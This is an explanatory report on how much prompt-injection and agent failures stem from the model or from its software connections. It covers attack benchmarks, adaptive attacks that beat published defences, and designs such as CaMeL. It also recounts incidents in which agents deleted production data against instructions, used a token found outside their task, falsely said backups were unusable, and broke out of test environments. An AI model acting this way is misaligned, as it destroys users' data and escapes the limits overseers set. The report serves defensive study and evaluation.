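Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers. Microsoft reported no known use of EchoLeak against customers, and the ShadowLeak disclosure included no evidence of victims. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. This is evidence of what they intend to do, but we can infer little from it about how often they succeed.

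The clearest figures on real use of prompt injection involve ordinary businesses. Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in 14 industries to plant lasting instructions in people's AI assistants, according to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*. Microsoft called the technique "AI Recommendation Poisoning", and the companies presumably wanted assistants to recommend them. The researchers counted distinct attempts, so the figure can't be converted into a rate per email or per user.

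In a February 2026 study, researchers from the security firm Quantstamp and three universities calculated the share of malicious "skills", add-ons that people install to extend coding agents. According to HackerNoob Tips, they analysed nearly 100,000 skills from two community registries and confirmed that 157, or about 0.16%, were malicious. This figure doesn't account for how often each skill was installed, and one popular malicious skill could affect more people than a hundred rarely installed ones. It also doesn't measure prompt injection, since a malicious skill can do its damage with ordinary code.

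The small number of known victims is mildly reassuring, but these attacks are hard to notice. An employee hit by EchoLeak would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, and a false memory planted by an email may do harm weeks later.

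## How much does changing only the model, or only the software, reduce prompt injection?

A company that retrains its model and changes nothing else can rerun the same attacks to measure how much the model mattered. If it keeps the model but adds a filter or removes a tool, the change in the results measures the effect of the software. This applies the but-for test to hundreds or thousands of attacks at once. It also has an advantage over investigating a single leak, because engineers can change one thing and run the events again. Few published tests isolate one change, however, because companies often change the model and its safeguards together.

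### What the tests count

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. If 20 of 1,000 hostile emails get the email assistant to forward a confidential file, the rate is 2%. Some tests give the attacker several attempts at each target and count the target as broken if any attempt works, which produces a higher number from the same attacks. An assistant that refused to open any email would score 0% on both measures without being useful, so researchers also report utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes with the defence switched on.

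For several years, the usual test for prompt injection has been *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated workplace by Debenedetti and colleagues with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which ran 13 models through AgentDojo, explains that the tasks cover banking, travel, the messaging service Slack and general office work. Each security test pairs something the user wants with something an attacker wants. AgentDojo then checks which tools the agent called and what changed in the simulated accounts, so the score depends on what the agent did rather than what it wrote.

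Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that their attacks and defences were relatively simple, and their tasks are now dated. *StepGuard* (2026) also uses a newer test, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes helpful outside instructions. This is more realistic, because a colleague's email may legitimately tell the assistant to use the attached template. An agent that ignored every instruction in an email would do well on a test containing only hostile ones, but users would soon abandon it because it would ignore legitimate instructions too.

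### Training a model to rank instructions

To reduce prompt injection by changing the model, developers mainly train it to rank instructions by source. The model developer's rules rank highest, followed by those of the firm that runs the assistant, and then the user's requests. Text that arrives through a tool, such as an email or a web page, ranks lowest, and the model should treat it as information, not as instructions. During training, the model sees many conflicts between sources, and the developer rewards it for following the higher-ranked one. When a hostile email contains a request for the March budget, a model that has learned this ranking should continue with the employee's task.

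The ranking is only a learned habit, so its value depends on how often it fails. Google DeepMind (2025) measured this for an earlier generation of Gemini models. It used an automated attacker to write effective injections, then trained Gemini to ignore them and do what the user had asked. SecurityWeek reports that one kind of adaptive attack, in which the attacker keeps revising a message until it works, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which is still a high rate. The newer model presumably differed in other ways too, so the training may not account for the whole drop.

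OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, its automated attacker. It tests indirect injection separately from direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranked rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. A user attacking the assistant has to contradict its rules more or less openly, whereas a planted instruction can look like part of the task.

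### The scores from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. For direct attacks, the share reached 99.99%. The security firm Gray Swan also tested the model for OpenAI on 1,810 selected attacks involving coding, tool use and computer use. The attacker got up to 15 attempts per scenario, and the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

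The failure rate fell about eighteenfold in OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but only about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks. The two tests count failures differently, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. Still, OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so we would expect a larger drop in OpenAI's tests if Astra had partly learned GPT-Red's patterns of attack. Gray Swan also tested Astra with its safeguards on, so the model may not account for all of the threefold improvement.

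Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test in the document. Anthropic ran its agent tests in coding and computer-use settings without the extra safeguards it applies to the product. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and that it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. A model can get better at ignoring a stranger's instructions in an email while getting worse at refusing a user's malicious requests.

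According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. In a more general Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even if the browser scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try, they can't rule out a true success rate of about 2%, because a rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes in 129 scenarios about 5% of the time (0.977 to the power of 129).

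Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% can be compared fairly only if both models faced the same attacks with equivalent safeguards. Both figures come from Gray Swan and allow 15 attempts, but that doesn't establish that the attacks and safeguards matched. The laboratories' own tests are even harder to compare. OpenAI's percentages are averages over attacks generated by its own attacker, while Anthropic often reports results by setting, by number of attempts and with safeguards on or off. VentureBeat criticised OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5 because it covered a single setting and used attacks the company already knew. OpenAI has since dropped that test, saying that recent models get nearly everything right.

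A buyer can't judge a model's resistance to prompt injection from its results in one environment. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

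### Changing one thing at a time

Anthropic has published one set of results in which the model and the safeguards vary separately. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment against a Claude model using a web browser, and Anthropic measured the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
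| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The rate for Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards is 13.8%. Switching only the model, to Opus 4.5, reduces it to 8.0%, a cut of 42%. Adding only the improved safeguards reduces it to 1.9%, a cut of 86%. Doing both reduces it to 1.4%, a cut of 90%. In this test the safeguards reduced the rate more than the better model did, although the two separate cuts again add up to more than 100%.

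Multiplying the two effects predicts the combined rate better. If Opus 4.5 lets through 58% as many attacks as Sonnet 4.5 whatever the safeguards are, the combined rate should be 58% of 1.9%, or 1.1%. The measured rate is slightly higher, at 1.4%, but each figure comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. The two defences therefore seem to have worked nearly independently, at least against this attacker.

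The table shows that the software's effect depends on which safeguards it includes. The old safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, while the improved ones stopped most of the attacks that still succeeded. The columns also don't neatly separate the model from ordinary code, because safeguards of this kind usually include classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognise hostile text.

Later figures show the same pattern. Prompt injection succeeded against the browser agent built on Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. Without safeguards, the rate ranged from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 5.9% for Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. The choice of model therefore makes a very large difference, but in May 2026 customers could get the safeguards and couldn't buy Mythos Preview.

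A better model can also leave less for the software to fix. OpenAI tested this on a related problem, unintended actions such as unauthorised purchases and data disclosures in simulated workplaces. Its products give the model a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI found that adding the policy cut the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Testing the policy on only one of these models would therefore give a misleading estimate of how much it helps the other.

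### A hundred attempts at one per cent

After Anthropic announced an attack success rate of about 1% against its browser agent, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described the figure as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". The risk grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once.

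Real results don't fit the assumption that attack attempts are independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a Gray Swan benchmark found that a single very strong attack got through Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, those rates would be 38% and 99%. The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some targets are far harder to break than others, and an attacker who has failed 50 times is likely to be facing a hard one.

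Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of all attempts succeed against the assistants at 2% of firms and none succeed at the other firms. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on every firm, the attacker has broken into only 2% of them instead of 63%. A firm's security staff can't tell from the average which of these situations they are in, and the difference matters to them.

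The assumption can also make the risk look smaller than it is. Attackers learn from their failures, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first, and they can reuse a successful message on other firms' assistants. But someone may notice the odd emails and block the sender after the first dozen.

A firm can avoid these complications by removing the channel that the attack needs. If the email assistant can't send anything to an address outside the firm, a hostile message can't make it email the budget to a stranger, whether the model follows 1% of such messages or all of them. This blocks only that route, so the data might still leave through a web link.

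### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

A low attack success rate is meaningful only if the attacks tested were strong. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, usually against a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead adapted their attacks to each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

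Two of the defences only rearrange the model's input, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. The success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks was as low as 1% against these defences, but the adaptive attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. MetaSecAlign, which changes the model itself, failed about as badly, with the attack success rate rising from 2% for the fixed attacks to 96% for the adaptive attacker.

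Filters did little better. Three of the four tested, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the actions from both runs, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know about it and 95% against one who did. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the human attackers together succeeded in every scenario, while an automated attack succeeded in 69%.

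The attackers in these tests had advantages that a thief writing to a firm's email assistant usually lacks. Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on computing power, and in the detector tests the attacker could see the detector's confidence score. The researchers accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks, and they warn against using their numbers to rank the defences, because the tests differed. They argue that passing a weak test is poor evidence for a developer's claim of security. A company that protects private mail should assume that somebody will eventually make a serious attempt to break in.

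The laboratories' later tests partly meet this criticism. Anthropic's browser figures come from tests against an adaptive attacker, and OpenAI's training with GPT-Red resembles the one approach that Nasr and colleagues considered promising. They note that in earlier work on image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when it kept generating new attacks instead of reusing a fixed set. Astra's improvement on Gray Swan's attacks suggests that the same is true to some extent of language models, although a selected set of existing attacks is an easier test than an attacker who has studied Astra.

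All 12 defences also relied on a neural network, either the agent's own model or a separate detector, to respond correctly to hostile text. None restricted what the agent could access or where its data could go. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting a network's judgement of hostile text, but not against defences that work even when that judgement is wrong.

### Keeping the model and changing the software

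Goel also ran each scenario of the small experiment with a defence in place. The model stayed the same, so we can directly compare two kinds of software defence. A content filter reduced the share of runs in which the agent followed injected instructions from nine in ten to five in ten. It was also slow, because the agent kept retrying around the filtered text. In the scenario with inherited secrets, removing the secrets from the agent's working environment cut unsafe runs from ten in ten to none, and the agent still completed every task.

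Ten safe runs in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%. This uncertainty hardly matters for the removed secrets, because a password that isn't there can't leak. It matters more for the filter, which had to recognise an attack. Goel found that this was difficult when the hostile instruction was mixed in with material the agent needed for its task.

Removing access can also make an agent less useful. In another scenario, Goel limited the agent to the tools its task required. Unsafe runs fell from four in ten to none, but completed tasks fell from seven in ten to six. That drop in completed tasks could be chance, but it could also be an early sign that the defence interferes with work enough that people will switch it off.

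### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

An email assistant can't give up its access to mail, so a more ambitious approach is to control how information moves through the agent. The best-known design is CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and acts and another that reads untrusted material. CaMeL adds labels that follow each piece of data, an idea computer security researchers had worked on since the 1970s.

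Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the March budget to the address in Priya's latest email. With CaMeL, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the email, extracts the address, fetches the budget and sends it.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
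3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the address and the budget as variables and labels each with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before the budget goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's policy. If only staff may read the budget and the address belongs to an outsider, the message doesn't go.

Suppose the email contains hostile text. The planning model never sees it, so the text can't add a step to the program or call another tool. But it may fool the second model into returning the attacker's address. Willison's two models alone wouldn't prevent that, because the assistant would be using the right tool with the wrong recipient. CaMeL's interpreter uses its labels to stop the message at the last step.

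The guarantee is that untrusted text can change a value but not the plan, and that values go only where the policy allows. It holds even if every attack on the second model succeeds, so 100 attempts don't weaken it. With an attack success rate of 1%, or even 0.01%, the chance of a breach grows with each attempt.

CaMeL depends on several things outside the models. The employee's request must be trustworthy, which it may not be if it includes text pasted from a stranger. Somebody at the firm must write a policy that fits its business, the labels must be accurate, and the interpreter must track data correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that the interpreter's reliance on Python makes correct tracking hard to prove, because Python programs can change a value's type as they run, jump elsewhere after an error and inspect their own code. The paper suggests using a language whose type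 system includes the labels, so that software could check the flow of data before anything runs.

The guarantee also does not cover whether a value is true. A hostile email could still make the assistant report a false delivery date or put the wrong amount on a payment to an approved supplier. The firm could lose money even though no data went anywhere forbidden.

CaMeL is less useful mainly because it plans first and reads later. If an employee writes "do what Priya asks in her email", the planning model can't write the steps, because they are in the email it isn't allowed to read. The assistant has to ask the employee or give up. Tests such as AgentDyn, which includes helpful instructions from outside sources, should expose this weakness more than older tests do. A strict policy also reduces usefulness, because it will block some legitimate messages.

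A simpler sandbox avoids some of this work but can't make the same distinctions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that a sandbox that allows outgoing mail also allows a plausible email full of stolen data. CaMeL checks each tool call, so it can let the assistant send a lunch invitation to an outsider but stop it from sending the budget to the same address.

Other designs have followed the same principle. *CaMeLoT*, from September 2026, adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. A rule might require approval before payment, for example. The aim is to check a plan against such rules before running it, including that required steps eventually happen and forbidden ones don't. Microsoft's FIDES also controls the flow of information. According to PYMNTS, it is meant to prevent indirect injection deterministically, meaning that prevention doesn't depend on how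 likely a model is to spot the attack.

### A rule that fits on a card

Most firms won't build an interpreter. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is much easier to adopt. In any one session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. If a job needs all three, a person should supervise the agent.

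The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property covers changing things as well as sending data out, so it also applies to an agent that could wreck a firm's records without leaking them. An agent can still do harm while following the rule. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and can post in public has only two of the properties, but a hostile message could make it post something damaging.

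The firm's email assistant has all three. The firm could require approval for every message, which brings back the problem of employees who stop reading the prompts. It could also split the job between one assistant that reads outside mail but can't send anything and another that sends mail but reads only internal documents. That works until the first assistant passes a summary to the second. The summary may contain the attacker's instructions, so the second assistant is now reading untrusted input, and the firm needs something like CaMeL's labels to track where the text came from.

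## Do any failures come from the connections alone, or from the model alone?

Prompt injection needs both a model that follows planted instructions and connections that make following them harmful. Some failures come from the connections alone. In 2025, a thief took data from companies through an AI product whose model played no part in the theft. Failures of the model alone are harder to find. In the best-known cases of a coding agent destroying data with no attacker involved, the agent also had more access than it should have.

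### The theft of tokens from Drift

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. It belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many companies linked Drift to Salesforce, where they stored customer records, and Drift held access tokens for these links.

In August 2025 somebody used those tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the campaign lasted from at least 8 to 18 August. Google, where the researchers work, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

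According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that the intruder got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, between March and June. The intruder later entered Drift's cloud environment, took the customers' tokens and used them. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, so it is unclear how the attack began.

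None of the known steps involved an output from Drift's model, so a model with perfect judgement would have made no difference. The tokens would have worked even with the chat agent switched off. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft later replaced other credentials, shortened login sessions on its internal systems and cut privileges, but it listed no change to the model.

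What the thief could do depended on where the stolen tokens worked and which accounts were linked to Drift. Drift's own traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, but the tokens also worked from elsewhere. If the receiving systems had refused them from other addresses, the thief would have needed a way to work from inside Drift's network. The thief also used Drift's tokens to read email at Google Workspace, but could reach only the few accounts that somebody had specifically linked to Drift, not other mailboxes at the same companies.

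By the but-for test, this failure came purely from the connections. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an ordinary sales program holding the same tokens would have been just as useful to the thief. AI may still have contributed indirectly, if companies gave Drift more access because they wanted a chat agent to do more for them.

### Tools that run twice

Connections can also fail by accident. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) describes a publicly reported flaw in Agno, a framework that developers use to build agents and link them to tools. Model providers often stream a response, sending it piece by piece. Agno's code did not match the way one provider streamed its responses, so the framework ran tools redundantly. In Langflow, another framework, a wrong setting made the whole sequence of steps run several times, duplicating tool calls.

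If the software carries out one request twice, a weather lookup does no harm, but a payment goes to the supplier twice. A better model wouldn't help, because the software would still duplicate a correct request.

The duplicate payments differ slightly from the Drift theft, which required no decision by a model. The payments did require a decision, but it didn't have to be a bad one. The unchecked clicks in Claude for Chrome are like the duplicate payments, because Claude did run but the choice of model made no difference.

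### A code freeze at Replit

A failure comes from the model alone only if it involves no attacker and no software bug. Two deletions of company data nearly meet this condition.

Replit is a service where people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to an article from The Register in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578*. The agent deleted his production database, which held live data.

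Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent's deletion of live data during development work was unacceptable and should never have been possible (Fortune, 2025). Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without letting it make any. Before that, SaaStr complained, the agent could alter live code even during a discussion. Lemkin's freeze seems to have existed only as text in the model's input, with nothing in the software to enforce it.

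The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier state. He recovered the data anyway, and Masad told users that they could restore a whole project with one click, according to The Stack. SaaStr says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. If so, this second mistake came partly from too little integration, but the model could still have told Lemkin that it didn't know.

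### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion of its production database to 24 April 2026. The company's founder gave an account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

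To delete the volume, the agent looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The volume held live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to pick up cars from firms that no longer had any record of their bookings.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete anything. He says Railway offered no way to restrict its tokens. Railway disputes this. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to one project or one environment, but he concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with access to the whole account.

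Abdelwahab's answer addresses only part of the complaint. Those narrower tokens limit where they can be used, but Crane also wanted limits on the type of action. If he had needed to manage web addresses for the live system, a token restricted to that system might still have been able to delete its data.

The agent afterwards wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, though Crane treats it as a confession. A model can later give a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its output, a failure that *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls post-hoc rationalisation. The agent also quoted the safety rule it had broken, which banned destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code. The rule's purpose plainly covered the deletion, although its wording didn't,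 because deleting a storage volume isn't a git command.

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent chose | To delete live data during a code freeze | To fix a mismatch by deleting a volume, using a token from an unrelated file |
| What its credentials allowed | Development work could reach the production database | A token made for managing web addresses could delete volumes anywhere in the account |
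| Missing confirmation | No mode in which the user could plan without risking changes | Railway's programming interface deleted at once, while its website allowed 48 hours to undo |
| Backups | They worked, although the agent said otherwise | Recent ones seemed lost, but Railway later recovered the data |
| Repair to the connections | Separate databases and a planning-only mode | The 48-hour delay now covers every route |

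In both cases, either a better decision or narrower access would have prevented the deletion. So neither failure came from the model alone, even though there was no attacker and Railway's software worked as designed. The excess access was an existing weakness, like the Jeep brake controller's acceptance of forged messages.

The PocketOS failure is harder to divide between the model and its connections because the agent searched for a token that nobody had given it for its task. The agent increased its own integration by looking through files, so one of the connections behind the harm resulted partly from its decisions. A list of the tools that PocketOS had assigned to the agent might not have included the token.

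The outcome also depended on how the agent deleted the data. Railway keeps a safety copy when somebody deletes a volume. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped a database from the inside asked for the same recovery and was told the situation was "very different". If the agent at PocketOS had erased the records from inside the database, an equally bad decision might have caused permanent loss.

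Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *I broke something* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, a person watching the agent can do little, so its actions have to be either checked in advance or reversible.

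### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, stopped working after engineers used Kiro, the company's coding agent. The Financial Times blamed the agent, while Amazon blamed an access setting.

According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system after engineers let Kiro make changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, a senior AWS employee said that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that AI had caused at least two outages in recent months.

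Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. It described the event as very small, saying the outage affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the outage was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", because the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts.

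These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Amazon's statement doesn't mention the reported decision to delete the environment, and everything the newspaper's sources described could have happened with a badly configured role. Amazon and the sources mostly named different causes of the same event, and both can be causes under the but-for test.

Amazon's comparison with other tools shows that an engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand, but the test is whether an engineer would have done so. If a competent engineer would have repaired the system without deleting the environment, the agent's choice was a cause, however broad the role was.

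Kiro's default setting of asking for authorisation doesn't settle the matter either. If Kiro asked and the engineer agreed, a person made the final decision, perhaps without looking closely. If somebody had switched the requests off, the agent's autonomy was one of the causes, even though a user had chosen the setting. The senior employee's account fits better with the requests being off, but it could also describe an engineer who approved everything.

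Three kinds of evidence would go a long way towards deciding the dispute:

- A record of the session would show what the engineer asked for, whether Kiro proposed the deletion, and whether anyone approved it.
- A comparison of the role the engineer used with the one the engineer should have had would show whether the intended permissions would have blocked the deletion. If they would have allowed it too, the misconfiguration was not a but-for cause.
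- Records of how engineers had handled the same problem before would show whether deleting and recreating the environment was normal practice. If it was, Kiro's choice was less of an error than it sounds.

Amazon's internal report on the outage may contain much of this, but the company never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. For now, the broad role is better established than the agent's choice because Amazon admits it. The agent's choice was probably a cause too, since four people described the incident and Amazon didn't address that point in its reply. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer to blame a setting. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check their account.

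Among other safeguards, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Review by a second person would help against a careless engineer, an overconfident agent or a role with too many permissions, so we can't infer from this safeguard which of these Amazon considered the main problem.

### A count of 385 faults

Individual incidents can't show how common each kind of failure is. The fault study that describes the Agno flaw includes counts, but they come from a particular kind of record.

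Shah, Morovati and colleagues searched GitHub for popular projects related to AI agents and selected 40 written in Python. They collected closed problem reports and accepted code changes from these projects. Keyword searches and other filters left 19,947 items. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to remove those that didn't concern bugs, which left 13,602. From these they drew a random sample of 385 that preserved the mix of project types.

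Two of the researchers read the sampled items in batches of 25, labelled each one's fault, symptom and root cause, and met after every batch to settle disagreements. Agreement on choosing the projects, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.32 in the first round and rose to 0.83 after they refined their criteria. They report no kappa for the fault labels, so it's hard to tell how far two people working separately would have agreed on them.

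| Part of the agent software | Faults | What most of them involved |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Incompatible software packages, poor error handling |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Wrong model settings, faulty scheduling of steps |
| Context and memory | 67 | Data in a form that the next component couldn't read |
| Tools and integration | 62 | Failed connections, missing files or credentials |

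The four counts add up to 370, not 385, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Infrastructure accounts for about 42% of the 370. Most of the examples given for the 86 "reasoning and control" faults are ordinary programming errors rather than bad decisions by models, such as a wrong file path, an incorrect count of the text sent to a model, or a loop that failed to stop.

None of the study's 12 categories of root cause is a poor choice by the model. The most common root cause, with 101 cases, is a mismatch between the form of data one component produces and the form the next one expects. The symptom closest to a bad decision is "agent behaviour anomalies", which includes an agent that repeatedly ignored its assigned role. The researchers recorded 24 of these anomalies and traced half of them to software that mishandled the agent's state, for example by losing track of earlier steps.

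The study can miss bad decisions by models, so it doesn't show that they are rare. People report a bug to a project when they think its programmers can fix it. Crane, for example, wrote about his deleted database in a public post addressed to Cursor's and Railway's customers, and no change to an open-source framework would have repaired the agent's judgement. The study also kept only problems that developers had resolved. Only 37 of the 385 items came from finished applications, while 234 came from frameworks for building agents.

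The study's filters removed more of the relevant cases. The researchers excluded problems that nobody could reproduce, but a model may choose badly once and well the next time from the same starting point. They also excluded users' mistakes, such as setting up the environment incorrectly, and a token with too much access could easily count as one. The study would therefore tend to miss both parts of the PocketOS failure, the agent's choice and the excessive permission.

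The researchers asked 145 developers to check the categories, and 122 said the categories broadly reflected their experience. This gives the categories some support, although the team recruited partly from contributors to the same projects. One respondent objected that many failures are "cases where the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong".

Even a perfect count of bugs wouldn't measure harm. Many of the infrastructure faults stopped the software from being installed or from starting, so the agent never had a chance to do damage such as deleting a database. The study is good evidence that many failures in agent software are ordinary engineering problems, but it provides little evidence about what share of damage comes from models' decisions.

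### Why the two sides are not symmetrical

Some failures can come from the connections alone, since someone with a stolen token can do harm without any decision by a model. A model's bad decision, however, needs some connection to change anything outside the model. Syed and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots, whose false statements people can usually check and correct. When an agent has authority over a bank account, the same error may have effects that are hard to reverse.

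A person can also serve as the connection. When Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, it could have done harm without any access to his database. If he had believed it and given up, he might have lost data he could have recovered. This is about as close as these cases come to a failure of the model alone, though access to the right documentation might have prevented the error.

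A simple tally of causes is misleading because some connection is a trivial cause of almost any outside harm, as in the email assistant's four leaks. Drift, Agno, Replit and PocketOS all had a cause in the connections, and only Replit and PocketOS also had one in a bad decision, but this two-to-one ratio doesn't show that firms should spend twice as much on permissions as on better models.

At Replit and PocketOS, the agent had access that its task didn't require, so narrower access would have prevented the loss without making the agent less useful. But suppose PocketOS had asked its agent to delete unused storage volumes. The agent would have needed a token that could delete volumes, and it could still have picked the wrong volume. Removing that permission would have made the job impossible. PocketOS could still have required approval or kept better backups, but it would have needed a model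 with better judgement to prevent the bad choice itself.

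## What happened when AI agents under test reached real systems in 2026?

To test whether a model can break into computers, developers have to permit it to try, so they rely on the boundary around the test network to keep its attacks away from real systems. In three sets of incidents that came to light in July 2026, agents under test attacked real organisations anyway, and the boundary was in a different state in each set.

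In OpenAI's case, the boundary between the test environment and real systems was closed, and the agents broke through it. In tests of Anthropic's models, the boundary was open by mistake, although the prompt described it as closed. In the third case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had opened the boundary on purpose.

All three organisations were running "capture-the-flag" or similar tests, in which the agent has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text called the flag. They had also switched off some of the safeguards that customers get, mainly the classifiers that block hacking, to measure the models' full capabilities.

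| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network boundary | Closed, apart from a shared software server | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Instructions on scope | Use only one specified flaw in the target | "No internet access", but no limits on where to look | No explicit limits on using the internet |
| When | 8 to 13 July, with warning signs from May | January, and from April | 25 to 28 July |
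| Models | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | An early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
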